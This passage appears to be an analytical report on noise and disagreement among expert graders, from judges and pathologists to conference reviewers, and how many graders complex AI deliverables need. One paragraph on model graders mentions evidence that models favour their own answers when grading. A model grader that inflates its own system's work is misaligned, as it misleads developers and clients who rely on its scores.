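| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the comment correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 |
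| Does it give enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 |

Kappa on correctness was low because the scientists judged most comments to be correct, which put chance agreement at about 80%. For AI-written comments alone, kappa was higher on correctness (0.47) but lower on significance (0.22), so the scientists agreed much more on whether an AI's criticism was correct than on whether it was significant.

### Agreement between model graders and experts

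Most tests of AI systems use a model for the bulk of the grading because experts are slow and expensive. HealthBench's published scores, for example, come from a single model grader, GPT-4.1. The usual argument is that the model grader agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

| Work graded | Measure | Experts | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval deliverables | Agreement, with ties counted as above | 70.8% | 65.7% |
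| HealthBench answers | Macro-F1 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic | 0.71 |
| US legal research | Kappa | 0.64 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| AI research reports | Agreement on the better of two | 79% | 84% |
| Legal work at three intended levels | Rank correlation with the intended order, from comparisons | 0.91 | 0.38 |

(Macro-F1 measures how well one grader's "met" and "not met" verdicts match another's, giving both verdicts equal weight. A perfect match is 1.)

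*Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the HealthBench check on 3,000 cases and closely reproduced the result, with GPT-4.1 scoring 0.707 compared with the published 0.709. For research reports, *DEER*'s 84% is an average over five model graders given guidance written by experts. Without the guidance or a list of qualities to assess, the figure was 68%.

GPT-5.4, the model grader that *Legal Research Bench* chose, matched the attorneys' majority on about 87% of items. Whether it did better than a typical attorney depends on what the attorneys' 83.4% agreement figure means. It did better if each attorney matched the majority 83% of the time, but worse if each matched it 92% of the time. Either way, the comparison slightly favours the attorneys, because each attorney's own grade helped determine the majority.

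A model grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still grade less well than they do. Suppose two physicians each depart from the usual view at random. A program that always gave the usual view would agree with either of them more often than they agreed with each other, even on questions where the usual view is wrong. Since the same model grader marks every item, its mistakes may also all go in one direction. GDPval's model grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts least when grading OpenAI's more capable systems, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favour their own answers. Averaging ten runs of such a grader would reduce its noise but not this bias.

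### Two committees for the same research papers

The largest audits of long technical documents concern papers written by people. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence analysed the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the second and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

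Both committees reviewed the same paper, usually with at least three reviewers each. Reviewers wrote their own reviews, then discussed the paper within their committee but not with the other one. In 2021 the form asked for an overall score from 1 to 10, with a short description of each level but no detailed rubric. The decisions were real, and the 2021 committees didn't know about the experiment, so the objection that people take less care over hypothetical cases doesn't apply.

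| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Papers rejected by one committee that the other accepted | 18% | 15% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Committees that accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. Compared with that baseline, the actual committees' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was about 0.34, almost the same as in 2014. The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

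After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, members said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. They stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. Borderline papers don't explain all the disagreement, though, since the committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers where each was unanimous.

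Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance in the 2014 scores into three parts, using about 6,000 reviews of all the submissions. Differences in quality between papers had a variance of 1.28, reviewers' general severity 0.24, and their individual opinions of particular papers 1.27. A noise audit would count the last two as system noise. Together they have a variance of 1.51, which makes system noise about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Level noise, the part due to severity, made up only 16% of that variance, a similar share to the rough estimate for the Second Circuit judges.

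These figures imply that the two committees should have agreed more than they did. Cortes and Lawrence's model predicts a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75 between averages of three reviewers, but the observed correlation was 0.55. The expected correlation they calculate, 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50, is closer to this, but it applies to two individual reviewers after correcting for severity. Reviewers on the same committee therefore seem to have agreed with one another more than with the other committee. Discussion may have drawn their scores together, much as the São Paulo judges went along with the first to vote. It apparently did little to bring the two committees closer, since the correlation between their average scores in 2021 was 0.58 before discussion and 0.59 after.

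### One expert's verdict on an AI research paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied only two cases, but in depth. They took the central questions of two machine learning papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper worth publishing at a top conference. An author of the original paper then graded the result on a form like the one NeurIPS uses.

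David Africa gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject"), and Viet Nguyen gave the other 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). Both were confident. They praised the literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas were similar to their own, but found the experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow.

Each paper had only one reviewer, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured, and no one can tell how much of a score reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer. The difference between the scores of 2 and 1 means very little, because the reviewers, Africa and Nguyen, may use the scale differently. Both knew that an AI had written the papers, and both are co-authors of the study.

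A reviewer who has already answered the question may also mark down a reasonable alternative. This can be a serious problem in finance. When *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) graded professionals' financial models of a company by how closely they matched another professional's model of the same company, the median score was 0.33 out of 1. Kirgis and colleagues had no comparable human baseline, such as a second team of researchers working on the same question, so it's unclear how these reviewers would have graded an outside expert's paper.

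Even so, the two rejections are probably right. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had about a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, and the chance is presumably lower for a paper that a reviewer considers far below the standard. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. The reviewers here also complained mainly about weak evidence, not about an approach that differed from their own.

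Some of the faults don't depend on a reviewer's taste. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as Africa and Nguyen and never recommended acceptance, although one outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers' agreement is limited support, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

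A single verdict is much less useful when the work is close to the standard. If an agent's paper had received a 4, another reviewer could easily have given it a 3, which would have changed the headline result from success to failure. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail on other research questions, no matter how many experts graded them.

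## What the audits share and where they differ

The audits report disagreement in many different ways, so it is hard to tell whether underwriters are noisier than judges, or judges noisier than doctors. This table shows the main results.

| Professionals | Cases | Time per case | Form of answer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 insurance underwriters | Unpublished | Unpublished | Premium in dollars | Median relative difference | 55% |
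| 50 Second Circuit judges | 4 files in which every judge chose prison | Unknown | Prison term | Median relative difference | 33% to 67% |
| 208 federal judges | 16 offenders on cards | Under 6 minutes | Prison term | Standard deviation as a share of the average | 61% |
| French trainee judges without a guideline | 48 divorces | Unknown | Monthly child support | Standard deviation as a share of the average | 21% |
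| 232 Polish exam candidates | 1 court file | 6.5 hours | Type of sentence | Two people agree | 39% |
| 115 pathologists | 60 breast biopsies each | About 16 minutes | One of four diagnoses | Two people agree; kappa | 70%; 0.58 |
| English mammogram readers | 86,287 first appointments | Unknown | Call back or not | Two people agree; kappa | 94%; 0.62 |
| 94 intensive care doctors | 5 sepsis vignettes | Unknown | One of five labels | Kappa | 0.29 |
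| Clinicians in the DSM-5 trials | Patients interviewed twice | One interview | Major depression or not | Kappa | 0.28 |
| HealthBench physicians | 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion | Unknown | Met or not met | Two people agree; kappa | 78%; 0.36 |
| GDPval graders | AI deliverables for 220 tasks | Over an hour | Win, tie or loss | Agreement, with a tie against a win or loss counted as half | 71% |
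| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | 882 papers | Unknown | Accept or reject | Two committees agree; kappa | 77%; 0.34 |

### Converting between the measures

In the first four rows the answers are amounts of money or time, so the results convert fairly easily. If people's judgments of a case follow a bell curve, the gap between two judgments has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single judgment. Half of the values on a bell curve lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the middle, so the median gap between two people is 0.674 × 1.414 = 0.95 times the standard deviation of a single judgment. The underwriters' median gap of 55% therefore implies a standard deviation of 55/0.95 = 58% of the average premium.

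The underwriters' spread is close to the 61% for the 208 judges, but neither figure is exact. A bell curve as wide as the underwriters' would put about 4% of premiums below zero, so the real premiums must be skewed. On a skewed (lognormal) curve, the same 55% implies a standard deviation of about 65%. The judges' 61% is probably a little high for a typical case, because it pools 16 offenders and the longest sentences contribute most of the variance. If the spread in each case was proportional to the average sentence, it was about 54% of that average. As far as these figures can show, the underwriters and judges were about equally noisy.

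The same conversion gives 35% to 70% for the four Second Circuit cases. The French trainees' judgments were much closer together, perhaps because they knew what the father had offered and what the mother wanted in each case.

Neither the 58% nor the 61% can be compared directly with a kappa. Suppose that underwriters with a 55% median relative difference price two risks, one worth about $13,000 and the other about $1.3 million, and the company asks only whether each premium is above $100,000. Nearly everyone will give the same two answers, so kappa will be close to 1. Now suppose that the relative difference is still 55%, but both risks are worth about $13,000 and the company asks whether each premium is above $13,000. Two underwriters will agree no more often than chance, so kappa will be about 0.

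Percent agreement has the same problem, and it also depends on the number of categories, as the Polish exam showed.

Even the kappas are hard to compare with one another. Four of them lie between 0.28 and 0.36, but this is weak evidence of a typical level of expert agreement. The sepsis figure depends heavily on its one easy vignette, so a different choice of cases would have spread the four apart. The table also doesn't show whether more time improves agreement, because the studies that allowed more time asked for different kinds of answers.

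### Borderline cases and severe cases

When people choose between categories, they disagree most about cases near a boundary. This claim is circular if a borderline case is defined as one that people disagree about. The breast biopsy and sepsis studies avoid that problem, because a separate panel had diagnosed the biopsy slides and the organisers of the sepsis study had planned in advance which vignette would be easy. Pathologists matched the panel's diagnosis much less often on atypia than on invasive cancer, and nearly all the doctors in the sepsis study recognised the easy case.

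When people choose an amount on a scale with no upper limit, the spread of their answers is often roughly proportional to the average answer (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997, *Assessing Punitive Damages*). The Second Circuit sentences show the same tendency, though not exact proportionality. The harshest and most lenient prison terms were 17 years apart for the extortionate lender and less than three years apart for the business owner who filed false tax returns. So the biggest gaps in years or dollars are likely to come in the most serious cases, even when everyone agrees they are serious.

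The insurer's audit can't test either pattern without its cases, and the Polish exam probably had only one file.

### General severity matters less than individual patterns

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review notice of the book *Noise*, reports that the book ranks pattern noise above level noise and, within pattern noise, stable differences between people above occasion noise. The audits support the first ranking better than the second.

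Pattern noise, which here includes any occasion noise, was generally larger than level noise. Level noise made up about 35% of squared system noise in the 1979 survey, 16% among the 2014 NeurIPS reviewers, less than a fifth in the Second Circuit by a rough estimate, less than a tenth among the sepsis doctors and about 4% among the HealthBench physicians. The main exception was the length of supervised time in the 1979 survey, where the judge's general severity mattered most. The radiologists' thresholds for recommending a biopsy also varied widely, but that study did not separate level noise from pattern noise.

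The biopsy studies cast doubt on the claim that stable differences outweigh occasion noise. They are the only audits in the table with repeat readings by the same people, and occasion noise seems to account for most of the disagreement in them. In the 1979 survey, occasion noise could have made up anywhere from none to a little over half of the pattern noise. Outsiders cannot separate the noise into any of these components for the insurer, the Polish exam or GDPval.

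### Did the professionals expect this?

The evidence that professionals overestimate how much they agree is more limited than its fame suggests. Only the insurer's executives estimated disagreement within their own organisation. The 828 executives surveyed for the book estimated disagreement among experts in general. No one asked the federal judges, the pathologists or the GDPval graders to predict how much they would disagree.

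Two findings give this some indirect support. Sepsis doctors who felt strongly confident agreed no better than the others, and pathologists did not want a second opinion on nearly half of the readings that differed from the panel's. But people who see many professionals at work may be less surprised by disagreement. Criminal defence lawyers see sentences from many judges, unlike the judges themselves, who see only their own. One such lawyer, responding to the 1979 survey on the blog Simple Justice, wrote that he would never have expected judges to agree closely.

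### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

Some noise comes from the scale people have to answer on. In the 1990s, Kahneman, Sunstein and colleagues studied this through punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each person ten invented cases in which an injured customer sued a company. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another rated how severely to punish it, also from 0 to 6, and a third set an award in dollars.

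The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 people's answers at random and taking the median. They did this twice for all 28 versions of the cases, with new juries each time, and checked how well the two sets of verdicts matched. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. In one case the average punishment rating was 5.1 out of 6, yet awards from the middle 95% of juries ranged from $500,000 to $15 million.

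Sunstein and colleagues blame "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference value. For example, a researcher might tell people that a certain sound counts as 5 before they rate the loudness of others. Without a modulus, people choose their own. Someone who rates two sounds 200 and 500 may agree completely with someone who rates them 10 and 25, since both hear the second as two and a half times as loud. The difference between their ratings is a kind of level noise, because one person uses larger numbers throughout.

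Some of the differences in dollar awards had a reason. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, the technical report of the experiment, found that company size had a pronounced effect on awards. In the case above, the median award was $2 million against a large company and $900,000 against a medium-sized one, although the punishment ratings were nearly the same. People apparently thought that it takes a larger award to punish a large company to the same degree.

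The contrast between outrage and dollars is real, but the headline correlations need some care. They compare medians of 12 people. Working backwards with the usual formula for averages, two individuals' punishment ratings would correlate at only about 0.4 to 0.5, and their dollar awards at about 0.1. A few enormous awards also pull down an ordinary correlation. Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithms of real jury awards are fairly predictable, but reply that plaintiffs and defendants live in a world of dollars. (Exxon, which had an interest in limiting such awards, paid for the study.)

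As a remedy, they also tested having juries rate punishment and then converting the rating to dollars with a formula based on everyone's answers. In 25 of the 28 versions, this came closer to the overall median award than the juries' own dollar awards did, and in the median case the error was less than half as large. Because they fitted and tested the formula on the same people, these results probably overstate its accuracy somewhat.

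Underwriters and judges also answer in dollars and years, so some of their noise may come from the scale, though they have reference points that jurors lack, such as market prices and maximum sentences. This explanation fits best for supervised time and fines in the 1979 survey, which depended far more on the judge than on the case. It may also help explain why attorneys were better at comparing pieces of AI legal work than at scoring them.

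But the scale can't be the main problem everywhere. Judges disagreed about whether to imprison a defendant at all, and pathologists with only four labelled diagnoses to choose from often contradicted their own earlier readings.

### Reasonable differences in values

The economist John Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, objects to comparing judges to people shooting at a target because sentencing has several goals, including deterrence, retribution and reform, which judges can legitimately weigh differently. Two judges can therefore give different sentences without either making a mistake, and the average of all the judges' sentences is not necessarily the right one.

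The 1979 survey partly supports him, since judges who saw the same card named different purposes for the sentence. Noise doesn't have to be random. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites Gilhooly and Sleeman's point that two judges who follow different fixed rules will produce noise even if both are perfectly consistent.

*Noise* partly concedes the objection by warning that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", meaning those with no true value. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) quotes this warning and asks whether sentencing isn't exactly that kind of judgment, which it is. An audit can still measure how much judges differ, but where there is no correct sentence, the equation can't show that reducing those differences reduces error.

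The argument against noisy sentencing then has to be about fairness. Each judge's view may be defensible, but the defendant gets one of those views by chance. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise means *unwanted* variability, and that he was thinking of organisations that want to speak with one voice. Nobody wants all film reviewers to agree. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* objects that this definition doesn't say who decides what is unwanted. That question is fairly easy when a court assigns the judge but much harder when people choose for themselves, since a patient who wants a cautious surgeon benefits when surgeons differ.

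Values also can't explain why people disagree with themselves. The pathologists in the skin study put a third of the slides in a different class the second time, and their values probably hadn't changed in between.

Kay also argues that variation helps a profession learn, much as evolution depends on random differences. This works only if someone compares the results. Economists do learn about the effects of prison from differences between randomly assigned judges. But an insurer that thinks its underwriters are 10% apart has no reason to check which ones price risks best. Kay answers that competition serves as the check, because insurers with good underwriters outperform the rest. That may be true in insurance, but courts don't face such competition.

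### Do published audits exaggerate?

In *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with Sood that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature. Other experts have challenged some of the studies in the book, according to Prospect. Kay writes that one well-known finding, that judges are harsher when hungry, did not survive further scrutiny.

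None of the results in the table depends on the hungry-judge finding, but the audits may have their own selection problem, which would make disagreement look larger than it usually is. An audit that found underwriters differing by only 12% would probably not have become well known. Organisers also tend to choose difficult cases, and the pathologists' agreement with the expert panel was well below the estimate for ordinary practice.

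Some audits are much less open to this suspicion. All of the Second Circuit's active judges took part, and the researchers published every sentence. The American Psychiatric Association surely hoped for high agreement on its own manual, yet it published a kappa of 0.28 for depression. The English mammogram readings come from routine screening, where no one selected hard cases, and their kappa of 0.62 is the highest in the table. Selection has probably made noise look larger than it is in everyday work, but it can't explain all of the noise.

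### Consistent but wrong

Reducing noise can also do harm if everyone converges on a bad answer. Prospect uses *Noise*'s own example of estimating the maximum load of a lift, where an overestimate is far worse than an underestimate. Suppose the safe load is 1,000 kg and three engineers estimate 900, 1,100 and 1,300 kg. If each engineer rates a third of the lifts, two-thirds of the lifts are unsafe. If they all adopt the average, 1,100 kg, every lift is unsafe, even though the mean squared error falls from about 36,700 to 10,000.

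*When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Parsons, Torenvlied and Bodini, 2025) explores a similar problem with a simulation. Four officers meet 1,000 residents at random and decide whom to detain, with advice either from a consistent algorithm or from a colleague whose advice varies randomly. When the advice was biased, random variation weakened its influence, and the officers relied more on what they already believed. Where the bias was towards detention, this led to fewer wrongful detentions but also fewer correct ones. The noise protected people from bad advice by making all advice less influential, without improving anyone's judgment.

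Parsons and colleagues also question whether noise audits are feasible, because noisier advice did not make the total number of detentions more variable. This is a weak argument against audits. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a total, which is why an audit compares answers to the same case.

People whose judgments are less noisy can be more biased. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* found that more reflective participants made smaller errors on probability problems, but their errors tended to go in the same direction. Less reflective participants made larger errors that partly cancelled out, so their average answer could be more accurate.

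But reducing noise sometimes reduces prejudice. If only some judges are harsher on defendants of a particular race, a rule that brings those judges into line with the others helps those defendants, though a rule that builds in the prejudice would make things worse. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination but argues that properly constructed ones have great promise for eliminating it.

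The danger therefore depends on how an organisation reduces noise. Averaging independent judgments leaves the bias unchanged, but discussion can change it. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) shows this with a later experiment in which about 3,000 people set punishments in groups of six. In a case about a defective yacht, the median individual award before discussion was $450,000, but the median jury award was $1 million. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews some twenty experiments on mock jurors and juries, and lists among their main findings that deliberation increased both the size of the awards and how much they varied.

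## How many expert graders a complex AI deliverable would need

The number of graders needed depends on what the grades are for. A client deciding whether to rely on one AI-written report needs an accurate score for that report. A developer comparing two AI systems needs only an accurate average over many reports, and a developer collecting training data needs labels good enough for a model to learn from. The calculations below are illustrations, because the best figures on the sources of disagreement come from judges and conference reviewers, not from people grading AI work.

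### Averaging several scores

If k graders work independently, their average score will differ from the average of a very large group of graders by a typical amount called the standard error:

standard error = system noise / √k

System noise was about 4.3 years in the 1979 survey of 208 federal judges. Halving the error takes four times as many people, so the average of four judges' sentences would typically be off by about 2.2 years, and the average of 16 by about 1.1 years.

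Whether 2.2 years is a large error depends on how much the cases differ. The reliability of an average takes this into account. It is the correlation to expect between the average scores of one group of k graders and those of another such group. The Spearman-Brown formula calculates it from r, the intraclass correlation for a single grader:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the 1979 survey, differences between cases accounted for 15.9 of the variance, differences in the judges' general severity for 6.5 and the remainder for 12.2, so r is 15.9/(15.9 + 6.5 + 12.2) = 0.46. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.72 for three judges. Reaching 0.8 takes five graders, and reaching 0.9 takes eleven.

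The 2014 NeurIPS reviewers, who were scoring long technical papers, happen to have the same intraclass correlation. Other studies of grading give very different answers:

| Work graded | Intraclass correlation, one grader | Graders for 0.8 | Graders for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German legal solutions (*BenGER*) | 0.63 | 3 | 6 |
| Offenders in the 1979 survey | 0.46 | 5 | 11 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2014 | 0.46 | 5 | 11 |
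| Answers to diabetes patients, overall score | 0.27 | 11 | 25 |
| Answers to diabetes patients, clinical accuracy | 0.09 | 41 | 91 |

Most AI deliverables would probably need more than 5 or 11 graders. The survey's offenders were deliberately extreme, whereas two reports that competing AI systems write for the same client will usually be much more alike. If the differences between cases had been half as large and the judges had disagreed just as much, the variance between cases would have been 4.0 instead of 15.9. Reaching 0.8 would then have taken 19 judges instead of 5, and reaching 0.9 would have taken 43 instead of 11.

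Fewer graders are enough if only the ranking matters and the same people grade every deliverable. Each grader's general severity then affects all the deliverables equally, so the 6.5 drops out of the calculation and the number of graders needed falls from 5 and 11 to 4 and 7.

A reliable average can still be wrong. If the graders all give extra credit for attractive formatting, adding more graders will raise the reliability but won't remove the extra credit from the score.

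### Better-or-worse verdicts

GDPval's graders, who compared an AI deliverable with a professional's, agreed about 71% of the time. Suppose that there are no ties, that every grader has the same chance q of picking the better deliverable, and that their mistakes are independent. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives a probability q of about 0.82 that a single grader is right. A majority of three is right if all three are or if exactly two are, which has a probability of q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 92%. For a majority of five, the probability is 96%.

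The 71% agreement rate is inflated because it counts a tie called by one grader as half an agreement and because it includes weak AI systems whose work is easy to reject. If graders agreed only 60% of the time about the best systems, each would be right 72% of the time, a majority of three 81% and a majority of five 87%. It would take thirteen graders to reach 95%.

The other assumptions matter even more. All three rows of this table are consistent with 71% agreement:

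| Situation | One grader right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, equally hard comparisons | 82% | 92% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| Everyone makes the same mistake in 10% of comparisons | 72% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 42% of comparisons are obvious and 58% are coin tosses | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

In the second row, the graders might all miss the same subtle flaw in a calculation, and no number of extra graders would correct that. In the third row, extra graders don't help, because everyone is already right about the obvious comparisons and a majority vote on the others is still no better than chance. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, likewise point out that majority voting works best when items are equally hard.

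There is some evidence that unequal difficulty weakens real panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations is more plausible, each labeled by 100 people. Ten of these people were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The calculation drew their labels independently for each question, so the shortfall comes from some questions being harder than others. These questions were short, and the effect could be smaller or larger for long reports.

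An organisation can check for unequal difficulty by giving a sample of deliverables to five graders each. The votes would split three to two in about 21% of comparisons in the first row of the table, but in 36% in the third. This check doesn't work for shared mistakes, because three-to-two splits would occur in 23% of comparisons in the second row, almost the same as the 21% in the first. To find shared mistakes, the organisation needs some deliverables whose faults it already knows, for example because someone planted them.

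### Deciding on one deliverable

When a client wants a verdict on a single deliverable, errors can't average out across many deliverables, so several graders are worth paying for. But a third grader is needed only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third can't change the majority. If the first two agree 71% of the time, the client needs a third 29% of the time, or 2.29 graders on average. For a deliverable that takes four hours to review, this uses about 9 expert hours instead of 12 and gives the same verdicts as having all three graders read it.

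When the grade is a score, the number of graders needed depends on how close the work is to the pass mark. System noise among the 2014 NeurIPS reviewers was about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. With that much noise, if the average score from all possible reviewers would be two points above the pass mark, a single reviewer will put the work on the correct side about 95% of the time. Reaching the same accuracy takes four reviewers if the average would be one point above, and 16 if it would be half a point above. At four hours per review, 16 reviews take 64 hours, and a client would often do better to accept that the work is borderline.

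Voting is also a poor way to handle serious errors that are hard to find. Suppose a long contract analysis gets a crucial clause wrong, each grader independently has a 50% chance of noticing, and anyone who notices rejects the work. A majority of three graders will reject it only half the time, even though at least one will notice the error 87.5% of the time. So graders should first record their scores independently and then compare what they found, and an error that the others can confirm should outweigh the vote.

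### Comparing two systems

A developer who wants to know which of two systems is better should usually give each deliverable to one grader and use the saved hours to grade more deliverables. Dorner and Hardt prove a similar result for programs that sort items into two categories, where one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate program if the budget is large enough. In their numerical checks of billions of combinations of accuracy, budget and label quality, one label per item was consistently best.

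For the same money, grading more items improves the comparison more than taking a majority vote on each item. With graders who are right 82% of the time, a single grader's labels preserve, on average, 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 65% of the true difference between the systems. A majority of three preserves 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 84%, which is 1.3 times as much. With one grader per item, the developer could instead grade three times as many items, which improves precision by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Dorner and Hardt show that the gain from a majority of three never exceeds a factor of 1.5, however accurate the graders are.

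The same logic applies to a system's average score on long deliverables. If G graders share the work equally, and k of them grade each of n deliverables, then:

variance of the average = variance between deliverables / n + pattern noise² / (n × k) + level noise² / G

Suppose a developer has 240 hours of expert time, enough for 60 four-hour reviews. The table uses the variances for the 2014 NeurIPS reviewers: 1.28 between papers, 1.27 for pattern noise and 0.24 for level noise.

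| Deliverables | Graders for each | Different graders | Standard error, in points out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 12 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 3 | 12 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 5 | 12 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

Grading each of 60 deliverables once is the best plan only if the developer spreads the work over many graders. With just two graders, it is slightly worse than grading 12 deliverables five times each, because an unusually harsh grader affects half of all the scores. Even with the best plan, if two separate teams of 12 graders each graded one system, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.35, so the systems would have to be about 0.7 points apart for the result to be convincing.

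In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues reached the same recommendation with real graders. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems, with three translators for each output. They then simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a repeat would rank the systems compatibly. For a fixed number of ratings, one rating per output was better than two. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated budgets for labelling data, and spreading the labels over more items also did better in all 15 comparisons, although this finding may not carry over to other kinds of work.

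Other research reaches the opposite conclusion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two systems more reproducible. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found that the best number of raters per item depends on the data and on what the study measures. For accuracy, one rater was best for toxic social media comments, but 40 to 100 were best for two other datasets on safety and offensiveness.

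Part of the conflict is about what counts as the right answer. Pandita and colleagues compared systems with the raters' most common answer, or with the whole spread of their answers. A study needs many raters per item to find out that 60% of people think a remark is offensive and 40% don't. A developer who wants to know how many clients would reject a report probably needs to know how opinion divides on each deliverable, but one who only wants a system's average expert score doesn't.

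Pandita and colleagues also show that analysts can underestimate how many ratings they need if they ignore that the same people rate many items. On the toxic comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy between two simulated systems, but it took 2,500 when the analysis accounted for raters working in batches. This is another reason to use many graders and to record who graded what.

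Dorner and Hardt's result also fails when new items are expensive, as they often are with complex work. GDPval's 220 tasks each took a professional an average of 9.5 hours to complete, without counting the time spent writing and checking the task. If the number of different graders is fixed, the best number per deliverable is:

√((cost of a new task / cost of a review) × (pattern noise² / variance between deliverables))

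With the NeurIPS variances, a 9.5-hour task and a four-hour review, the best number of graders per deliverable is 1.5, so one or two do about equally well. With a one-hour review, which is closer to GDPval's, the best number is 3.1. This suggests that GDPval's three graders per deliverable were not wasteful if the alternative was writing more tasks. But a developer who tests ten systems on the same tasks pays for the tasks only once, which brings the best number back towards one.

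GDPval's design still requires many expert hours. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three deliverables from each system for every task, and three graders judged each deliverable. That makes 1,980 comparisons per system, or about 2,000 expert hours at an hour each. If each comparison took four hours, grading one system would take about 8,000 hours, or roughly four people working full-time for a year.

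### Labelling training data

Developers also use human verdicts to train AI systems. Often they train a reward model, a program that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the verdicts are wrong, the system can learn to produce worse answers.

Many verdicts may be wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used a program to flag doubtful labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences, and it flagged 39% of 321,600 labels. Two sensible people may prefer different answers, so a flagged label isn't necessarily wrong, and the 39% is better read as a sign of how much disagreement the data contains.

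Reward models can learn from quite noisy labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels scored 0.843 on a standard test, where guessing gives about 0.5. The score fell to 0.757 when half of the training labels were random, and to 0.532 when all of them were.

However, noise does more damage than some researchers had thought when a program trains a model by checking the model's answers against reference answers. Earlier studies reported that models could learn maths almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined one of the datasets behind this claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed these, models trained on wrong answers were 8–10% less accurate than models trained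 on right ones. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human mistakes. They checked 600 examples in which people had translated questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and another verified it. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

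With the 240-hour budget, a developer could get either 60 labels from single graders or 20 labels from majorities of three. If each grader is right 82% of the time, about 18% of the single-grader labels would be wrong, compared with 8% of the majority labels. Zhu and Kang's results suggest that the better labels might add only a point or two of accuracy, which seems too little to justify losing two-thirds of the examples. But they studied maths problems with a definite answer, and didn't test this trade-off directly.

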